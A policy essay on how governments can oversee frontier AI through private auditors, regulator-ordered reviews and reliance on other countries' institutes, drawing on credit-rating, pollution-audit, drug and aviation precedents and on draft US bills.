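Demand for private evaluators is about to rise sharply. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a White House pledge that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*; Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The pledge is not legally binding. On 3 December, the companies and the chairs of the administration's AI task force set the end of the month as the deadline for hiring external safety auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI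 Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

They have four weeks to find auditors, and few organisations can do the work. Non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research have the deepest knowledge but small teams. Specialist companies such as Apollo Research earn most of their money from developers. Accounting firms have plenty of staff who can check whether a company followed its procedures, but few who could tell if an evaluation understated a model's abilities. The British government counted about 520 firms selling AI assurance in 2024, but most of them check ordinary business systems.

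Accreditation of AI assurance firms hardly exists yet. Britain's national accreditation body covers laboratories that test concrete or blood samples, but in a 2025 plan for AI assurance the government judged it too early to accredit firms because there were no agreed standards. It preferred to start by certifying individual professionals. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

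Anthropic has circulated a looser draft bill in Congress. Evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

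Banning payment by results is weak protection, since an evaluator also wants the company to hire it again. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, had the same problem. They earned their money mainly from investors until they began charging borrowers, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average while only Moody's charged borrowers, but the gap disappeared once both did.

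Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage securities could approach several credit rating agencies and choose the one that gave the best rating. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 of these securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83 per cent of them, according to the official US inquiry. Regulators had used such ratings since the 1970s to decide how much capital financial firms had to hold, but the Securities and Exchange Commission got clear legal power to supervise the agencies only in 2006. An AI evaluator with six possible clients would have even more to lose than a rating agency by offending one of them.

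An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that a government can correct much of the bias that arises when companies choose and pay their own auditors (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and measured some of the plants again. Auditors working under these rules were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

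The regulator could do this only because somebody could repeat the measurements. Using the earlier hypothetical figures, a state that did all its own testing would need 38 evaluators. If private firms did the testing and the state repeated a quarter of it, the state would need about ten. It would also need people to write the standards and manage the firms, so it might cut its staff by half but could not cut nearly all of them.

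Supervising outside checkers can become a large job. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with accounts that its auditor had approved, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board spent nearly $400 million in 2024. Its 2023 inspections found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46 per cent of the audits examined. The inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better.

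The FRONTIER Act would also have private verifiers judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. That judgement is partly political, and unless the Under Secretary's rules defined it closely, firms that developers pay would be deciding how much danger the public should accept.

### Reviews ordered by the regulator

British financial regulators keep more control over outside experts. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can order a firm to pay for a report by a "skilled person", usually a consultancy, law firm or accountant. The regulator writes the questions. It can choose the reviewer or approve the firm's choice, and it keeps a panel of reviewers it has vetted.

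The regulator at the time ordered about 30 reviews in 2007–08 and about 140 in 2010–11, after the financial crisis. Its main successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has recently ordered very roughly 30 to 80 a year. A narrow review may cost tens of thousands of pounds and a large one several million. If the average were £500,000, 50 reviews a year would provide £25 million of expert work, about 40 per cent of AISI's planned budget for 2026–27.

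A similar power would suit AISI. Anthropic dropped part of METR's review, which a developer could not do if the state had written the terms.

A regulator that hires outside experts still needs the legal power to act on their findings. In January 2014 the FCA appointed the consultancy Promontory to examine how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The report took until September 2016 and found widespread bad treatment. The FCA would not publish it in full, so a committee of MPs did so in February 2018. That July the FCA announced that it could not discipline the managers responsible, largely because the law did not cover most lending to businesses.

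### Relying on other governments

Countries that cannot afford their own testers may be able to rely on another country's. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, launched a network of AI institutes in November 2024. They test the same models and compare methods, partly because small differences in how they set up a test can change the result. The network cannot require developers to give anyone access to their models.

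Burnham's offer of AISI's expertise to other countries goes further. Sharing tests is efficient because a model's hacking skill is the same in every country. But AISI gets its access through agreements with developers, and may need their consent to share what it learns. A country that depended on AISI would also have lost its information about new American models in September, when AISI lost access to them.

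Smaller drug regulators have long used the work of larger ones, a practice the World Health Organization calls reliance. The relying agency reads the other regulator's full assessment, checks that the product is the same and makes its own decision. Richer countries do this too. Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has had a fast route for drugs approved by trusted regulators, including those of the United States, the EU, Japan and Australia. The British regulator aims to decide within 60 days in simple cases and 110 in harder ones.

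An agency that relies on other regulators needs enough expertise to choose between them when they disagree. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, and six months later the European Medicines Agency recommended refusing it because the evidence of benefit was too weak. A country relying on both would have had to understand the trials to decide which regulator to follow.

Reliance would be harder for AI. There is rarely a full assessment to read, particularly now that CAISI keeps its evaluations within government. Some risks are also local, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili. Smaller institutes could test models in their own languages and rely on AISI to test for hacking abilities. They would also need legal power to act on the results, which most lack.

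Aviation shows how several layers of reliance can fail together. Most countries accepted the American regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and that regulator had left much of the detailed checking to Boeing's employees. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. After the second, China grounded the aircraft within a day, and the EU followed before the United States did. European officials then insisted on reviewing parts of the design themselves, which they could do only because they had kept their own engineers.

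### Should law or capacity come first?

People who want to build capacity before regulating worry that legislators will otherwise write rules nobody in government understands. One example is the threshold of 10^26 operations, which President Biden's 2023 order on AI used and American states copied, although it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. An agency that had spent two years testing models might have suggested something better.

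AISI supports their case because, without a statute, it became the most capable of these institutes. An agency with powers it cannot use may also be worse than none, since companies learn they can ignore it while the public assumes someone is checking. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress required companies to report serious cyberattacks, officials still had not settled what they must report.

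The argument for passing a law before building the capacity to enforce it is that legislatures seldom fund duties an agency might have one day. CAISI tested models for two years, and Congress still gave it very little money. Companies also have little reason to prepare for rules that may never come, and training evaluators isn't very profitable if nobody is required to hire them.

In 1962 the US Congress required proof that drugs worked, including drugs already on sale. The FDA had far too few staff to review those drugs, so it asked the National Academy of Sciences to assemble panels of outside experts. By 1984 the agency had ruled on 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Many of those would presumably have stayed on sale if Congress had waited until the FDA was ready. But the work took more than 20 years, which would be far too slow for AI.

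A law for frontier AI should therefore give the regulator access and emergency powers immediately, fund hiring in the same Act, and leave detailed standards until the staff are in place. The SAFE AI Act's timetable roughly follows this order. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had the worst combination, with short deadlines and no money to meet them.

### Does a light regime buy time or hide the problem?

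Supporters of light regulation can argue that no state will keep up with frontier AI, however much it spends, because even good tests soon become too easy. A licensing body that could not judge the models would either delay useful ones, including those that defenders need, or approve everything and give official endorsement to models it did not understand.

Disclosure needs far fewer officials, and it makes evidence available to anyone able to understand it. Private groups such as METR have already found errors in developers' reports. Light laws can also pass, as they have in three states, while Congress has not enacted any of its heavier proposals.

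Opponents reply that a disclosure law shows only what companies choose to write and not to redact. In a letter to Senate leaders in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set those standards and independent auditors to check them. Under SB 53, each developer also defines its own risk thresholds. If no official can read a safety plan critically, the state may not discover that a plan is bad until something goes wrong.

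A light law can also take away government powers. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on, and a narrow power at least protects companies from arbitrary orders like those of last summer.

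Evidence from restaurants suggests that how well disclosure works depends heavily on who does the inspecting. In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about 20 per cent. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the data and attributed the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak before the grades began. Even if the first study was right, public inspectors had visited the kitchens and awarded the grades, whereas SB 53 is closer to letting AI developers grade themselves.

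A light law is easier to defend if the state uses it to learn. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions. To do that well, it will need to employ people who understand how developers train their models.
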